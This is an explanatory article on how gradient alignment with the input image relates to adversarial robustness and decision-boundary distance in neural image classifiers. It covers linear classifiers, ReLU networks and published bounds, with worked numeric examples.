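# Gradient alignment, adversarial robustness and distance to the decision boundary in image classifiers

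## Adversarial perturbations, boundary distance and input gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixels of an image and returns one of a fixed list of classes, such as "dog" or "frog". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can change the class they return. Adversarial robustness is resistance to such changes. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, noticed that the input gradients of networks trained for robustness, which measure how strongly each pixel affects the output, resemble the image itself, although the networks were not trained for this. The input gradients of ordinary networks look like noise. Gradient alignment measures the resemblance, and the distance from an image to the classifier's nearest decision boundary measures robustness. Since 2019,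 researchers have studied whether the two measures rise together and why they should.

### Boundary distance and robust accuracy

The network takes an image as a vector x. For a colour image of h by w pixels, x has 3hw coordinates, each an intensity between 0 and 1. For each class i, the network computes a score Ψᵢ(x), called the logit. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. It keeps their order, so the prediction F(x) is the class with the highest logit. The decision boundary consists of the points where two classes tie for the highest logit, and crossing it changes the prediction.

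An adversarial perturbation is a small vector e for which F(x + e) differs from F(x). For example, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) changed only the lowest-order bit of each pixel and caused misclassifications by Inception v3, a network trained on the thousand classes of the ImageNet photo collection.

The length of the shortest such perturbation measures how robust the classifier is at x. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, write this boundary distance as

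ρ(x) = inf { ‖e‖ : F(x + e) ≠ F(x) },

where ‖e‖ is the length of e and "inf" stands for the smallest value that the lengths reach or approach. The true class of the image does not appear in the formula. That makes ρ(x) meaningful for unlabelled images, but it also means that a wrongly classified image can have a large ρ(x), and that a classifier with the same answer for every image has infinite ρ(x) everywhere. Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2020), in *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training*, close that loophole by giving misclassified images a negative distance.

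The distance to the decision boundary depends on the norm used to measure it. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes over all coordinates. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, regardless of how many change. If all d coordinates change by ε, the perturbation has maximum norm ε and Euclidean norm √d·ε. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, d is 3,072. Shifting every value by 8/255, which is hard to see, gives a Euclidean norm of about 1.74. Turning one pixel from black to white gives almost the same Euclidean norm, √3 or about 1.73, but a maximum norm of 1, which is about thirty times larger than 8/255. A classifier can therefore be robust in one norm and fragile in the other. Carlini and Wagner regard neither norm as a perfect measure of what people perceive as similar. Work on alignment with the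 image mostly uses the Euclidean norm because angles and inner products are part of Euclidean geometry.

Much of the wider literature reports robust accuracy instead of boundary distance. Robust accuracy at size ε is the share of test images that the classifier gets right both unperturbed and under every perturbation of length up to ε, which means the correctly classified images whose boundary distance ρ(x) exceeds ε. A single value does not show how the distances are distributed above or below ε. If half of the test images are correctly classified and have boundary distances above 0.5, robust accuracy at 0.5 is 50%, whether those distances are 0.51 or 5. Two classifiers with equal robust accuracy can therefore have very different median distances, and a comparison between alignment and robustness may come out differently depending on which measure of robustness is used.

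### What an attack can establish

Computing ρ(x) exactly is impractical for a large network, so researchers run an attack, an algorithm that searches for an adversarial perturbation. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on ρ(x). If it finds a perturbation of length 0.8, then ρ(x) is at most 0.8, but the attack may have missed a shorter one.

A lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary is much harder to get. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, derive one from the gap g, at an input x, between the logit of the predicted class and that of another class. If the gap can shrink by at most L per unit of distance, no perturbation shorter than g/L can close it. The smallest value of g/L over all other classes is a guaranteed lower bound. The bound is hard to compute because L has to hold throughout a neighbourhood of x and is difficult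 to find for a deep network.

An attack can fail even when the decision boundary is close to the image, and this has misled people. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5% and looked like a strong defence. Carlini and Wagner then built attacks that succeeded on every image they tried. Distillation had made the earlier attacks fail, but it had not moved the boundary far from the images.

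Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an attack that takes repeated small steps to raise the classifier's loss. After each step, it moves the image to the nearest point within a fixed distance ε of the original. In the maximum-norm form, each step shifts every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient.

The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for a short perturbation e, with no fixed size, by minimising ‖e‖² + c·f(x + e), where f stays positive until a chosen target class has the highest logit. A search finds the smallest constant c at which the attack still succeeds, which gives the ‖e‖² term as much relative weight as possible.

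PGD is therefore the natural choice for measuring robust accuracy, and the Carlini-Wagner attack for measuring boundary distance. The Carlini-Wagner attack takes a lot of computation. When testing their design choices, Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 gradient steps for each of 20 values of c. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes the attack as generally more powerful than a one-step gradient attack, and as a common stronger benchmark for defences.

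### Two ways to train a robust classifier

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to lower the average loss L, a number that is large when the network gives the true class y a low probability. Adversarial training lowers the loss on attacked images instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the goal as a problem with two nested parts:

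min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner part is to find the worst perturbation δ of each training image, which PGD does approximately. The outer part is ordinary training on the perturbed images. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used this method to train networks that correctly classified more than 89% of images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% of CIFAR-10 images under the strongest attacks they tried.

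Such percentages mean little without the perturbation size. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained and attacked one type of network on CIFAR-10 using PGD under the maximum norm. Robust accuracy was about 50% at a perturbation size of 8/255 but about 31% at 16/255. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training also affects accuracy on unperturbed images, improving it when training data are scarce. With the full training set, this accuracy declines as the training attack gets stronger.

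The other method needs no attack. Double backpropagation, which Etmann and colleagues take from a 1992 paper by Drucker and Le Cun, adds the squared length of the loss gradient to the loss:

(1/N) Σₙ [ L(xₙ, yₙ) + λ ‖∇L(xₙ, yₙ)‖² ].

Here N is the number of training images and ∇L is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. The penalty is meant to limit how much an attacker can raise the loss with a short step e, since the increase is at most about ‖e‖·‖∇L‖. This approximation holds only close to the image, which is one reason a small gradient at x does not by itself guarantee that the boundary is far away. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. Etmann and colleagues varied λ in their 2019 experiments to obtain a series of models ranging from fragile to robust.

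Both methods limit how much the loss can change near a training image, and neither contains a term that compares the gradient with the image.

### Input gradients and the puzzle of 2018

An input gradient has one entry per pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which some output of the network changes as that value changes. Which output matters. Researchers use the gradient of a single logit, of the difference between two logits, or of the loss, and the three need not point the same way. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class k, the connection is

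∇L = Σ over j ≠ k of pⱼ (∇Ψⱼ − ∇Ψₖ),

where pⱼ is the probability of class j. The loss gradient is thus a weighted sum of gradients of logit differences, and when one wrong class holds nearly all the remaining probability, it points along a single one of them. The gradient of the predicted logit alone can point elsewhere, since a change of the image may raise that logit and its competitors together and leave the prediction as it was.

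A saliency map is an input gradient displayed as an image. Etmann and colleagues use the term for the gradient of the predicted class's logit. People commonly interpret the pixels with large gradients as the parts of the image that decided the classification. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli treat this interpretation as an assumption that needs testing. For ordinary networks, the maps are so noisy that researchers have averaged them over many copies of the image with added noise before interpreting them.

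Tsipras and colleagues displayed the loss gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, with no processing other than scaling and clipping extreme values. The ordinary networks' gradients showed no coherent pattern, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed the edges and other visible features of the pictured object. They then changed images along the loss gradient, going much farther than the perturbation sizes used in training. With the adversarially trained networks, this often produced images that looked like members of another class, while the ordinary networks yielded noisy versions of the original.

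Tsipras and colleagues argued that the gradient resembles the image because people do not react to small perturbations either, so training a network to ignore them brings it closer to human vision. This is plausible, but it does not explain why the gradient should resemble the image to any particular degree, or why the resemblance should grow with boundary distance. The evidence was also limited to pictures judged by eye, and they called their experiments exploratory.

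Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found evidence that perceptually aligned gradients are not peculiar to adversarial training. They used networks made robust by randomised smoothing, which averages a network's output over many copies of the image with random noise added. Gradient ascent on a chosen class's logit again produced images with recognisable features of that class, even though the underlying network in their main experiments had trained on noisy images rather than attacked ones. They described the root cause as still unclear, and Etmann and colleagues introduced the subject in a 2019 talk as "An Unexplained Phenomenon".

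### Three quantities with one name

Explaining the phenomenon requires a measurement, and the literature uses the name "gradient alignment" for three different ones.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion define gradient alignment as the average cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the loss gradient at a random nearby point, where each pixel value differs from the original by at most ε. They were studying a failure of adversarial training with a one-step attack in place of PGD. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, the accuracy of a network trained this way fell from 40.1% to zero under PGD but jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% under the one-step attack, and its gradient alignment collapsed at the same time. Gradient alignment in this sense measures local linearity, or how nearly constant the gradient is around an image, not whether the gradient resembles the image. A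 two-class linear classifier has a gradient alignment of 1 whatever its weights, even if its decision boundary is very close to every image.

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues also measure a cosine, between the gradient of a logit difference and the direction in image space from x to the closest example of the nearest other class. This measure corresponds to the second part of what Tsipras and colleagues observed, that images turned into members of another class as the search followed the gradient.

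Etmann and colleagues introduced the comparison with the image itself. They take the inner product of the image with the gradient of the predicted logit and divide it by the gradient's length. "Alignment" without a qualifier means this quantity. It depends on where the zero point of the pixel scale lies. Subtracting the average image from every image in a collection changes the angle between each image and its gradient, but not the direction from one image to another. They hypothesised that alignment increases with distance to the decision boundary, and that people see this increase as a clearer saliency map.

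## Linear classifiers, where alignment equals distance

For a linear classifier without a constant term, alignment and boundary distance are the same number. Etmann and colleagues started from this case, and their hypothesis about deep networks generalises it. The short proof also shows what can make the two quantities differ, even in a linear classifier.

### Two classes and no constant term

The simplest image classifier has two classes and a vector z of weights, one for each pixel value. It computes the score

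Ψ(x) = x·z,

where x·z is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. The decision boundary consists of the points with score zero, which form a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) through the origin and at right angles to z.

A perturbation e changes the score from x·z to x·z + e·z. To reach the boundary, e·z has to cancel x·z. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits |e·z| to at most ‖e‖·‖z‖, and e attains this limit when it points along z or directly against it. No perturbation shorter than |x·z|/‖z‖ can therefore reach the boundary, and one of exactly that length does. This gives

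ρ(x) = |x·z| / ‖z‖.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the perturbation −(x·z/‖z‖²) z, which moves x to the closest point on the hyperplane. The paper's attack on deep networks repeats this step, recomputing the gradient each time, until the prediction changes.

The weight vector z is also the input gradient of the score, since a small change in one pixel value changes the score by that pixel's weight times the change. Replacing z with the gradient ∇Ψ(x), which exists for any differentiable network, gives the alignment of Etmann and colleagues:

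α(x) = |x·∇Ψ(x)| / ‖∇Ψ(x)‖.

With more than two classes, Ψ is the logit of the predicted class. For the two-class linear classifier, α(x) = ρ(x) for every image.

For example, let x = (3, 4) be an image with two pixels, ignoring the usual limit of 1 on pixel values, and let z = (0.6, 0.8) be the weight vector. The image has length 5 and the weight vector has length 1. Their inner product is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, so the alignment and the distance to the boundary are both 5. Because the weight vector points in the same direction as the image, the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is −x, which turns the image into (0, 0).

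If δ is the angle between the image and the gradient, then

α(x) = ‖x‖·|cos δ|.

Alignment and distance don't depend on the length of the gradient, so doubling all the weights leaves both unchanged. They do depend on the length of the image. Doubling both pixel values, to (6, 8), keeps the angle the same but raises alignment and distance to 10. A brighter image therefore has a higher alignment at the same angle, so differences in alignment between images partly reflect differences in brightness. Dividing by ‖x‖ removes this effect and leaves |cos δ|, the cosine alignment. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also divide boundary distances by image length before averaging them over a test set. For the linear classifier, their relative distance equals the cosine alignment.

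The largest possible alignment is ‖x‖, which requires a gradient parallel to the image. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) compares a classifier with such gradients to a matched filter bank, which is used in radar and sonar to classify a signal by finding the template with the largest inner product. Among templates of a fixed length, the best match for a signal is a scaled copy of it. A linear classifier can match only one direction, because its gradient is z at every image. The linear case can therefore explain why alignment and distance should rise together, but not how a robust network comes to have a gradient at each image that resembles that image.

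The equality also depends on the Euclidean norm. Under the maximum norm, the formula of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divides by the sum of the absolute weights instead of ‖z‖. For z = (0.6, 0.8), the distance is then 5/1.4, or about 3.6. In d dimensions, the sum of the absolute weights ranges from ‖z‖ to √d·‖z‖. CIFAR-10 images have d = 3072, so two linear classifiers with the same alignment at an image can have maximum-norm distances that differ by a factor of up to √3072, or about 55.

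### Adding a bias

Most classifiers add a constant b, called the bias, so that the score becomes x·z + b. The gradient is still z, and the alignment does not change. The boundary distance does, because a perturbation now has to cancel x·z + b:

ρ(x) = |x·z + b| / ‖z‖.

The bias slides the boundary away from the origin without turning it. The boundary now lies at a distance |b|/‖z‖ from the origin, while α(x) is still the distance from x to the parallel hyperplane through the origin. Since these two hyperplanes are |b|/‖z‖ apart, the distances from x to them cannot differ by more than that:

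|ρ(x) − α(x)| ≤ |b| / ‖z‖.

Etmann and colleagues state the upper half of this, ρ(x) ≤ α(x) + |b|/‖z‖, and point out that it is most meaningful when |b|/‖z‖ is small compared with the alignment. When it is not small, the two quantities can be far apart, as three classifiers of the image (3, 4) show:

| Weights z | Bias b | Alignment α(x) | Boundary distance ρ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
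| (1, 0) | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With z = (1, 0) and b = −2, the boundary is the vertical line where the first coordinate equals 2. The image is 1 away from that line but 3 away from the vertical axis, the parallel line through the origin. The upper bound on ρ(x) is 3 + 2 = 5, five times the true distance. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues criticize the bound in general as relatively loose because of how it handles bias terms.

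With z = (0.8, −0.6) and b = 2, the weights are at right angles to the image, so the alignment is zero. The bias alone determines the class, and the image is still at distance 2 from the boundary. Ranking these last two classifiers by alignment would put the less robust one first.

Walker and colleagues prove that when the bias is limited, an aligned gradient allows the largest boundary distance. For a given image x, they consider all linear models that classify it correctly and whose bias, divided by the length of the gradient, is at most some λ. (With several classes, they apply the limit to differences between the true class and each other class.) The boundary distance of such a model is at most ‖x‖ + λ, and a model with its gradient parallel to the image attains this maximum. However, alignment does not guarantee a large distance. With gradient z = (0.6, 0.8) and bias b = −4.9, the gradient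 is perfectly aligned with the image (3, 4), but the boundary is only 0.1 away.

Etmann and colleagues also give a second reading of the bias, which turns the inequality into an equation. They absorb the bias into the image by moving it along z:

ξ = x + (b/‖z‖²) z.

Then ξ·z = x·z + b, so ρ(x) = α(ξ), which means that the image's distance to the boundary equals the alignment at the shifted image. For z = (1, 0) and b = −2, the shifted image is (1, 4), with alignment 1. For z = (0.8, −0.6) and b = 2, it is (4.6, 2.8), with alignment 2. Both alignments match the distances in the table. The shift is the same for every image, so it moves the whole collection until the boundary passes through the origin.

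### Several classes

A linear classifier with more than two classes has a weight vector wⱼ and a bias bⱼ for each class j, and its logits are Ψⱼ(x) = x·wⱼ + bⱼ. Let i be the predicted class. Another class j overtakes it where the difference Ψᵢ − Ψⱼ falls to zero. This difference is itself a linear score, with weights wᵢ − wⱼ and bias bᵢ − bⱼ, so the two-class formula applies to it. The boundary distance is the smallest of the resulting distances:

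ρ(x) = min over j ≠ i of (Ψᵢ(x) − Ψⱼ(x)) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the region where the classifier predicts class i as a polyhedron that contains x, and ρ(x) is the distance from x to the polyhedron's nearest face.

The class on the other side of that face is the rival class, which doesn't always have the second-highest logit. Suppose the logit for "dog" exceeds the logit for "wolf" by 1 and the logit for "frog" by 3, and the weight vector for "dog" is 0.5 away from the one for "wolf" and 3 away from the one for "frog". The boundary with "wolf" is then 1/0.5 = 2 away and the boundary with "frog" is 3/3 = 1 away, so "frog" is the rival class.

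Etmann and colleagues define the binarised alignment from the difference between the predicted logit and the logit of the rival class k:

α†(x) = |x·∇(Ψᵢ − Ψₖ)(x)| / ‖∇(Ψᵢ − Ψₖ)(x)‖.

For a nonlinear network, the gradients at x replace the weight vectors, both here and in the choice of the rival class. For a linear classifier without biases, Ψᵢ − Ψₖ equals x·(wᵢ − wₖ), so ρ(x) = α†(x). With biases, ρ(x) and α†(x) differ by at most |bᵢ − bₖ|/‖wᵢ − wₖ‖.

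The ordinary alignment α has no such guarantee, because adding the same function of x to every logit can change each logit's gradient arbitrarily without changing any probability, prediction or loss value (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020, *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*). These stay the same because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

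In another example with the image (3, 4), one class has the weights (0.6, 0.8), the other has (−0.6, −0.8), and there are no biases. The classifier predicts the first class, and both α and α† are 5. Adding (0.2, −1.4) to both weight vectors changes the predicted class's weights to (0.8, −0.6), which are at right angles to the image, so α drops to 0. The difference between the weight vectors is still (1.2, 1.6), so α† and the boundary distance remain 5. The loss is also unchanged, so training that only lowers the loss cannot favour either version. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that the gradient of a single logit may be uninformative about how a network distinguishes classes. The binarised alignment avoids this problem.

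### Where the origin lies

The classifier with z = (1, 0) and b = −2 has alignment 3 and boundary distance 1 at the image (3, 4). Subtracting (2, 0) from every image moves this one to (1, 4). Changing the bias to 0 moves the boundary with the images, so they are classified as before. The boundary distance is still 1, but the alignment has fallen from 3 to 1.

Subtracting a vector m from every image changes the bias to b + m·z but does not change z or ρ(x). The alignment becomes |(x − m)·z|/‖z‖, which can be any nonnegative value, depending on m. Alignment therefore depends on the choice of origin, unlike boundary distance.

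For two classes, alignment equals distance at every image when the origin lies on the boundary. For several classes, the two are equal if all logits tie at the origin. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, the origin is the all-black image, and there is no particular reason for the logits to tie there. Moving the origin to a point where they tie would restore the equality, but that point differs between classifiers, so this does not give a common scale for comparing models.

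Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* that deep networks behave in the same way. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 units on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then built a second network for values from −1 to 0 by changing only the first layer's biases to cancel the shift. Both networks had 98.3% accuracy and identical input gradients. Multiplying each gradient entry by its pixel value, a common way to make saliency maps, gave different maps for the two networks. The entries of such a map add up to x·∇Ψ(x), whose absolute value is the numerator of the alignment.

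Dividing all pixel values by the same number divides alignment and boundary distance by that number and leaves angles unchanged. Scaling some coordinates differently from others, as normalisation by colour channel can do, changes the angles too. If the second coordinate of every image is halved, (3, 4) becomes (3, 2), and the classifier's weights must change from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 1.6) to keep its predictions the same. Its cosine alignment then drops from 1 to about 0.81, while α and ρ both become about 2.9.

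Etmann and colleagues warn that alignment depends on normalisation and colour space. Alignment values from experiments that prepare their images differently are therefore not directly comparable. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) regard raw image and gradient values as not comparable with each other, so they compare their edge maps instead.

Etmann and colleagues also warn about using alignment to measure how interpretable a saliency map is. In MNIST, the background is 0, so the gradient there adds nothing to x·∇Ψ(x) but still increases ‖∇Ψ(x)‖ in the denominator. A network may well recognise a 4 partly by the absence of a stroke across the top that would make it look like a 9. A saliency map that highlights this gap is informative, but the highlighted pixels can only lower the alignment.

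This, too, depends on the preprocessing. The PyTorch forum thread *In the Examples, why they are using transforms.Normalize((0.1307,), (0.3081,)* gives 0.1307 as the mean of the MNIST training pixels and 0.3081 as their standard deviation. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation changes the background value from 0 to about −0.42. The gradient in the gap of the 4 then also contributes to the inner product in the numerator, and raises it if extra ink there would lower the logit for 4.

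## What separates alignment from distance in a deep network

A linear classifier has the same gradient at every image, but a deep network's gradient differs between images and can change on the way from an image to the decision boundary. Alignment and boundary distance differ in a deep network for three reasons. The offset gap comes from the biases throughout the network. The rival-class gap comes from using the gradient of one logit instead of the difference between two. The curvature gap comes from treating the network as linear all the way to the boundary. Etmann and colleagues derived bounds on the offset and rival-class gaps, but only experiments can show how large the curvature gap is.

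### Linear patches and the linearised distance

Most image classifiers consist largely of ReLU units. Each unit computes t, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, and outputs relu(t) = max(t, 0). The unit is on if t is positive and off otherwise. As long as a change to the image switches no unit on or off, every layer multiplies its input by fixed weights and adds constants, so each logit is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. This also holds with max pooling, which outputs the largest of several neighbouring values, as long as the same value stays the largest.

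Images that share a pattern of active units form a patch with flat faces. At a face, a unit switches on or off and the gradient changes abruptly, although the logits change continuously. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) describes the decision boundary as a union of flat pieces from different patches, joined along lower-dimensional faces. The boundary point closest to an image can lie on a piece in another patch, or on an edge where two pieces meet.

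Within one patch, the distance formula for linear classifiers still applies, with gradients in place of the weight vectors. Etmann and colleagues use it to define the linearised distance,

ρ̃(x) = min over j ≠ i of (Ψᵢ(x) − Ψⱼ(x)) / ‖∇Ψᵢ(x) − ∇Ψⱼ(x)‖,

where i is the predicted class. The class j that gives the minimum is the rival class. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, had derived the same fraction for a pair of classes by replacing the curved boundary between them with a tangent plane. For a network with n classes, ρ̃(x) takes n gradients per image, far fewer than a Carlini-Wagner attack.

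Let l(x) be the radius of the largest ball around x in which every logit is linear up to a constant. If l(x) ≥ ρ(x), the shortest adversarial perturbation stays inside the ball, and the linearised distance ρ̃(x) equals the true distance ρ(x). Etmann and colleagues point out that this condition typically fails in practice, because units switch well before the prediction changes. Even then, the ball contains no boundary point closer than ρ̃(x), so ρ(x) is at least the smaller of l(x) and ρ̃(x).

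### A logit as a gradient part plus an offset

Since a logit is linear within a patch apart from a constant, it has the form

Ψᵢ(x) = x·∇Ψᵢ(x) + βᵢ(x),

where βᵢ(x), the offset term, stays the same until the image enters another patch. Theorem 1 of Etmann and colleagues, the homogeneous decomposition, shows where the offset comes from:

βᵢ(x) = sum over all biases b in the network of b · ∂Ψᵢ(x)/∂b.

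Each bias contributes its value times the rate at which the logit responds to it. This is because doubling the image and all biases doubles the sums in the first layer. ReLU and the later layers preserve the doubling, so every logit doubles. By Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions, a function that scales in this way equals the sum of its arguments, each multiplied by the function's derivative with respect to it. The pixels give the term x·∇Ψᵢ(x), and the biases give the offset. The theorem also applies to networks with skip connections, pooling and batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales values inside the network. The means that batch normalisation subtracts count as biases.

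For example, take a two-class network whose score depends only on the first pixel:

s(x) = relu(x₁) + 3·relu(x₁ − 2) − 1.

At x₁ = 3, both units are on. The score is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 and its derivative is 4, so the gradient part is 3·4 = 12 and the offset is −7. The second unit's bias of −2 contributes −6 to the offset because the network multiplies that unit's output by 3, and the final bias contributes −1. At x₁ = 1.5, the second unit is off, the derivative is 1, and the offset is −1. The offset therefore varies from image to image, unlike the bias of a linear classifier.

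The decomposition also explains why alignment depends on the choice of origin. Subtracting a vector m from every image and adjusting the biases to compensate moves m·∇Ψᵢ(x) from the gradient part to the offset, but leaves the linearised distance unchanged.

Without biases, the offset is zero and each logit equals x·∇Ψᵢ(x). The numerator of ρ̃(x) is then the inner product of the image with the gradient of the logit difference, which gives

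ρ̃(x) = α†(x).

This holds exactly for any network depth and number of patches, but only for the binarised alignment, not the ordinary alignment α(x). Since ρ̃(x) is a linear estimate, alignment can still differ from the true boundary distance.

### The offset gap and the rival-class gap

For a network with biases, let g be the gradient of the predicted logit and g† the gradient of the difference between the predicted and rival logits, both at x. Let β† be the difference between the two offsets, and let a hat mark a vector divided by its length. Inserting the decomposition into the definition of ρ̃(x) gives

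ρ̃(x) = x·ĝ† + β†/‖g†‖.

The binarised alignment α†(x) is the absolute value of the first term, and the offset gap, |β†|/‖g†‖, is the absolute value of the second. If the two terms have the same sign, ρ̃(x) is α†(x) plus the offset gap. If they have opposite signs, ρ̃(x) is α†(x) minus the offset gap when the first term is larger in magnitude, and the offset gap minus α†(x) when the second is larger. In this last case, more alignment at the same offset gap means a shorter linearised distance.

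The rival-class gap arises because α(x) uses g where α†(x) uses g†. These gradients can point in quite different directions, because changes that raise both logits together cancel in their difference. The values α†(x) and α(x) differ by at most |x·(ĝ† − ĝ)|, which is at most ‖x‖·‖ĝ† − ĝ‖.

Theorem 2 of Etmann and colleagues combines the two gaps:

ρ̃(x) ≤ α†(x) + |β†|/‖g†‖ ≤ α(x) + ‖x‖·‖ĝ† − ĝ‖ + |β†|/‖g†‖.

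They print only these upper bounds, but their decomposition limits the linearised distance from below as well. For any two numbers a and b, |a + b| and |a| differ by at most |b|. Setting a = x·ĝ† and b = β†/‖g†‖ gives

|ρ̃(x) − α†(x)| ≤ |β†|/‖g†‖.

Adding the limit on the change from α†(x) to α(x) gives

|ρ̃(x) − α(x)| ≤ ‖x‖·‖ĝ† − ĝ‖ + |β†|/‖g†‖.

The upper half of this inequality limits the linearised distance when alignment is low. The lower half guarantees a linearised distance of at least α(x) minus the two gaps, which explains why high alignment can indicate robustness. If the gaps together exceed α(x), this lower bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

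If θ is the angle between g and g†, then ‖ĝ† − ĝ‖ = 2 sin(θ/2). At 60 degrees this is 1, so the limit on the rival-class gap equals ‖x‖. This limit carries no information, because α(x) and α†(x) both lie between 0 and ‖x‖ anyway. In practice, much smaller angles make the limit useless. For PGD-trained networks on CIFAR-10, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues measured an average cosine alignment of 0.031. At that value, the limit exceeds the alignment itself once g and g† are about 1.8 degrees apart.

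The difference between α(x) and α†(x) can be much smaller than this limit, because only the component of ĝ† − ĝ along the image affects the alignment. Etmann and colleagues therefore use the inequalities to explain how alignment and linearised distance can diverge. Their measurements of the individual terms differed between MNIST and ImageNet.

### A network with two pixels

A score with two ReLU units is enough to separate alignment, linearised distance and true distance:

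s(x) = relu(x₁) + relu(x₂) − 1.

A positive score means one class and a negative score means the other. With a single score, α and α† are the same, so there is no rival-class gap. The decision boundary consists of the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a ray going straight down from (1, 0), and a ray going straight left from (0, 1).

At the image (3, 0.5), both units are on, the score is 2.5, and the gradient is (1, 1), with length √2. The alignment is 3.5/√2 (about 2.47) and the linearised distance is 2.5/√2 (about 1.77), so they differ by the offset gap, 1/√2 (about 0.71).

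Following the gradient downhill from the image gives a linear estimate of the boundary at (1.75, −0.75). The score there is still 0.75, because the second unit switches off when x₂ reaches zero and lowering x₂ further no longer lowers the score. The closest boundary point is the corner (1, 0), where the slanted segment meets the vertical ray, so the true distance from the image is √4.25, or about 2.06.

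| Image | Alignment α†(x) | Linearised distance ρ̃(x) | Boundary distance ρ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 4.24 | 3.54 | 3.54 |
| (3, 0.5) | 2.47 | 1.77 | 2.06 |
| (0.2, −0.1) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

At (3, 3), the straight path to the boundary stays in one patch, so the linearised distance is exact. The image (0.2, −0.1), whose negative value is possible after normalisation, lies on the other side of the boundary. The second unit is off there, so the gradient omits the increase in score that would come from raising x₂ above zero. Raising both pixels therefore reaches the boundary in a shorter distance than the linear estimate. The linearised distance can be too short or too long, even for the same network.

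This score is convex, so it never falls below its linear approximation at any point. On the positive side of the boundary, the score falls no faster than the approximation, so ρ̃(x) is never greater than the true distance to the boundary. On the negative side, the score rises at least as fast as the approximation, so ρ̃(x) is never less than the true distance. Logit differences in a trained network are generally not convex, so these bounds do not carry over to them.

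Theorem 3 of Etmann and colleagues removes the offset by moving the image, as in the linear case. The shifted image is

ξ = x + (β†/‖g†‖²) g†,

which lies exactly one offset gap away from x, along the gradient or against it. Its inner product with ĝ† equals ρ̃(x). If γ is the gradient at ξ of the logit of the class predicted at x, then

ρ̃(x) ≤ |ξ·γ̂| + ‖ξ‖·‖ĝ† − γ̂‖.

If ξ has the same predicted class as x, the first term is the alignment α(ξ). A corresponding lower bound also holds, so ρ̃(x) and |ξ·γ̂| differ by at most ‖ξ‖·‖ĝ† − γ̂‖.

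In a network, unlike in a linear classifier, the shift can move the image into a patch with a different gradient. For the image (3, 0.2) and the two-unit score, ξ is (2.5, −0.3), where the second unit is off and the gradient is (1, 0) instead of (1, 1). The alignment is 2.26 at the original image and 2.5 at ξ, which is farther from the linearised distance of 1.56. Etmann and colleagues note that the theorem is useful only if ξ is reasonably close to x and γ points in nearly the same direction as g†.

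### The curvature gap

The curvature gap is the difference between the true distance ρ(x) and the linearised distance ρ̃(x). In a ReLU network, the logits bend only at the faces between patches, so "curvature" here means the combined effect of the faces between the image and the boundary. A network without biases can still have a curvature gap. For example, the score relu(x₁) + relu(−x₁) + x₂ has no biases, and at (0.5, 1) both α† and ρ̃ are about 1.06, but the closest boundary point is the origin, so ρ is about 1.12.

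The linearised distance ρ̃(x) can differ from the true distance even when the decision boundary is flat. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) cites evidence that the boundaries of deep networks have low mean curvature near data samples, and approximates them locally by hyperplanes. But the accuracy of the linearised distance also depends on the gradient staying the same between the image and the boundary. For example, the score relu(x₁) + 3·relu(x₁ − 2) − 1 has a flat boundary at x₁ = 1, which is 2 away from an image with x₁ = 3. At that image, the score is 5 and the gradient has length 4, so ρ̃(x) is 1.25. This is less than the true distance because the gradient's length falls from 4 to 1 between the image and the boundary, although its direction stays the same.

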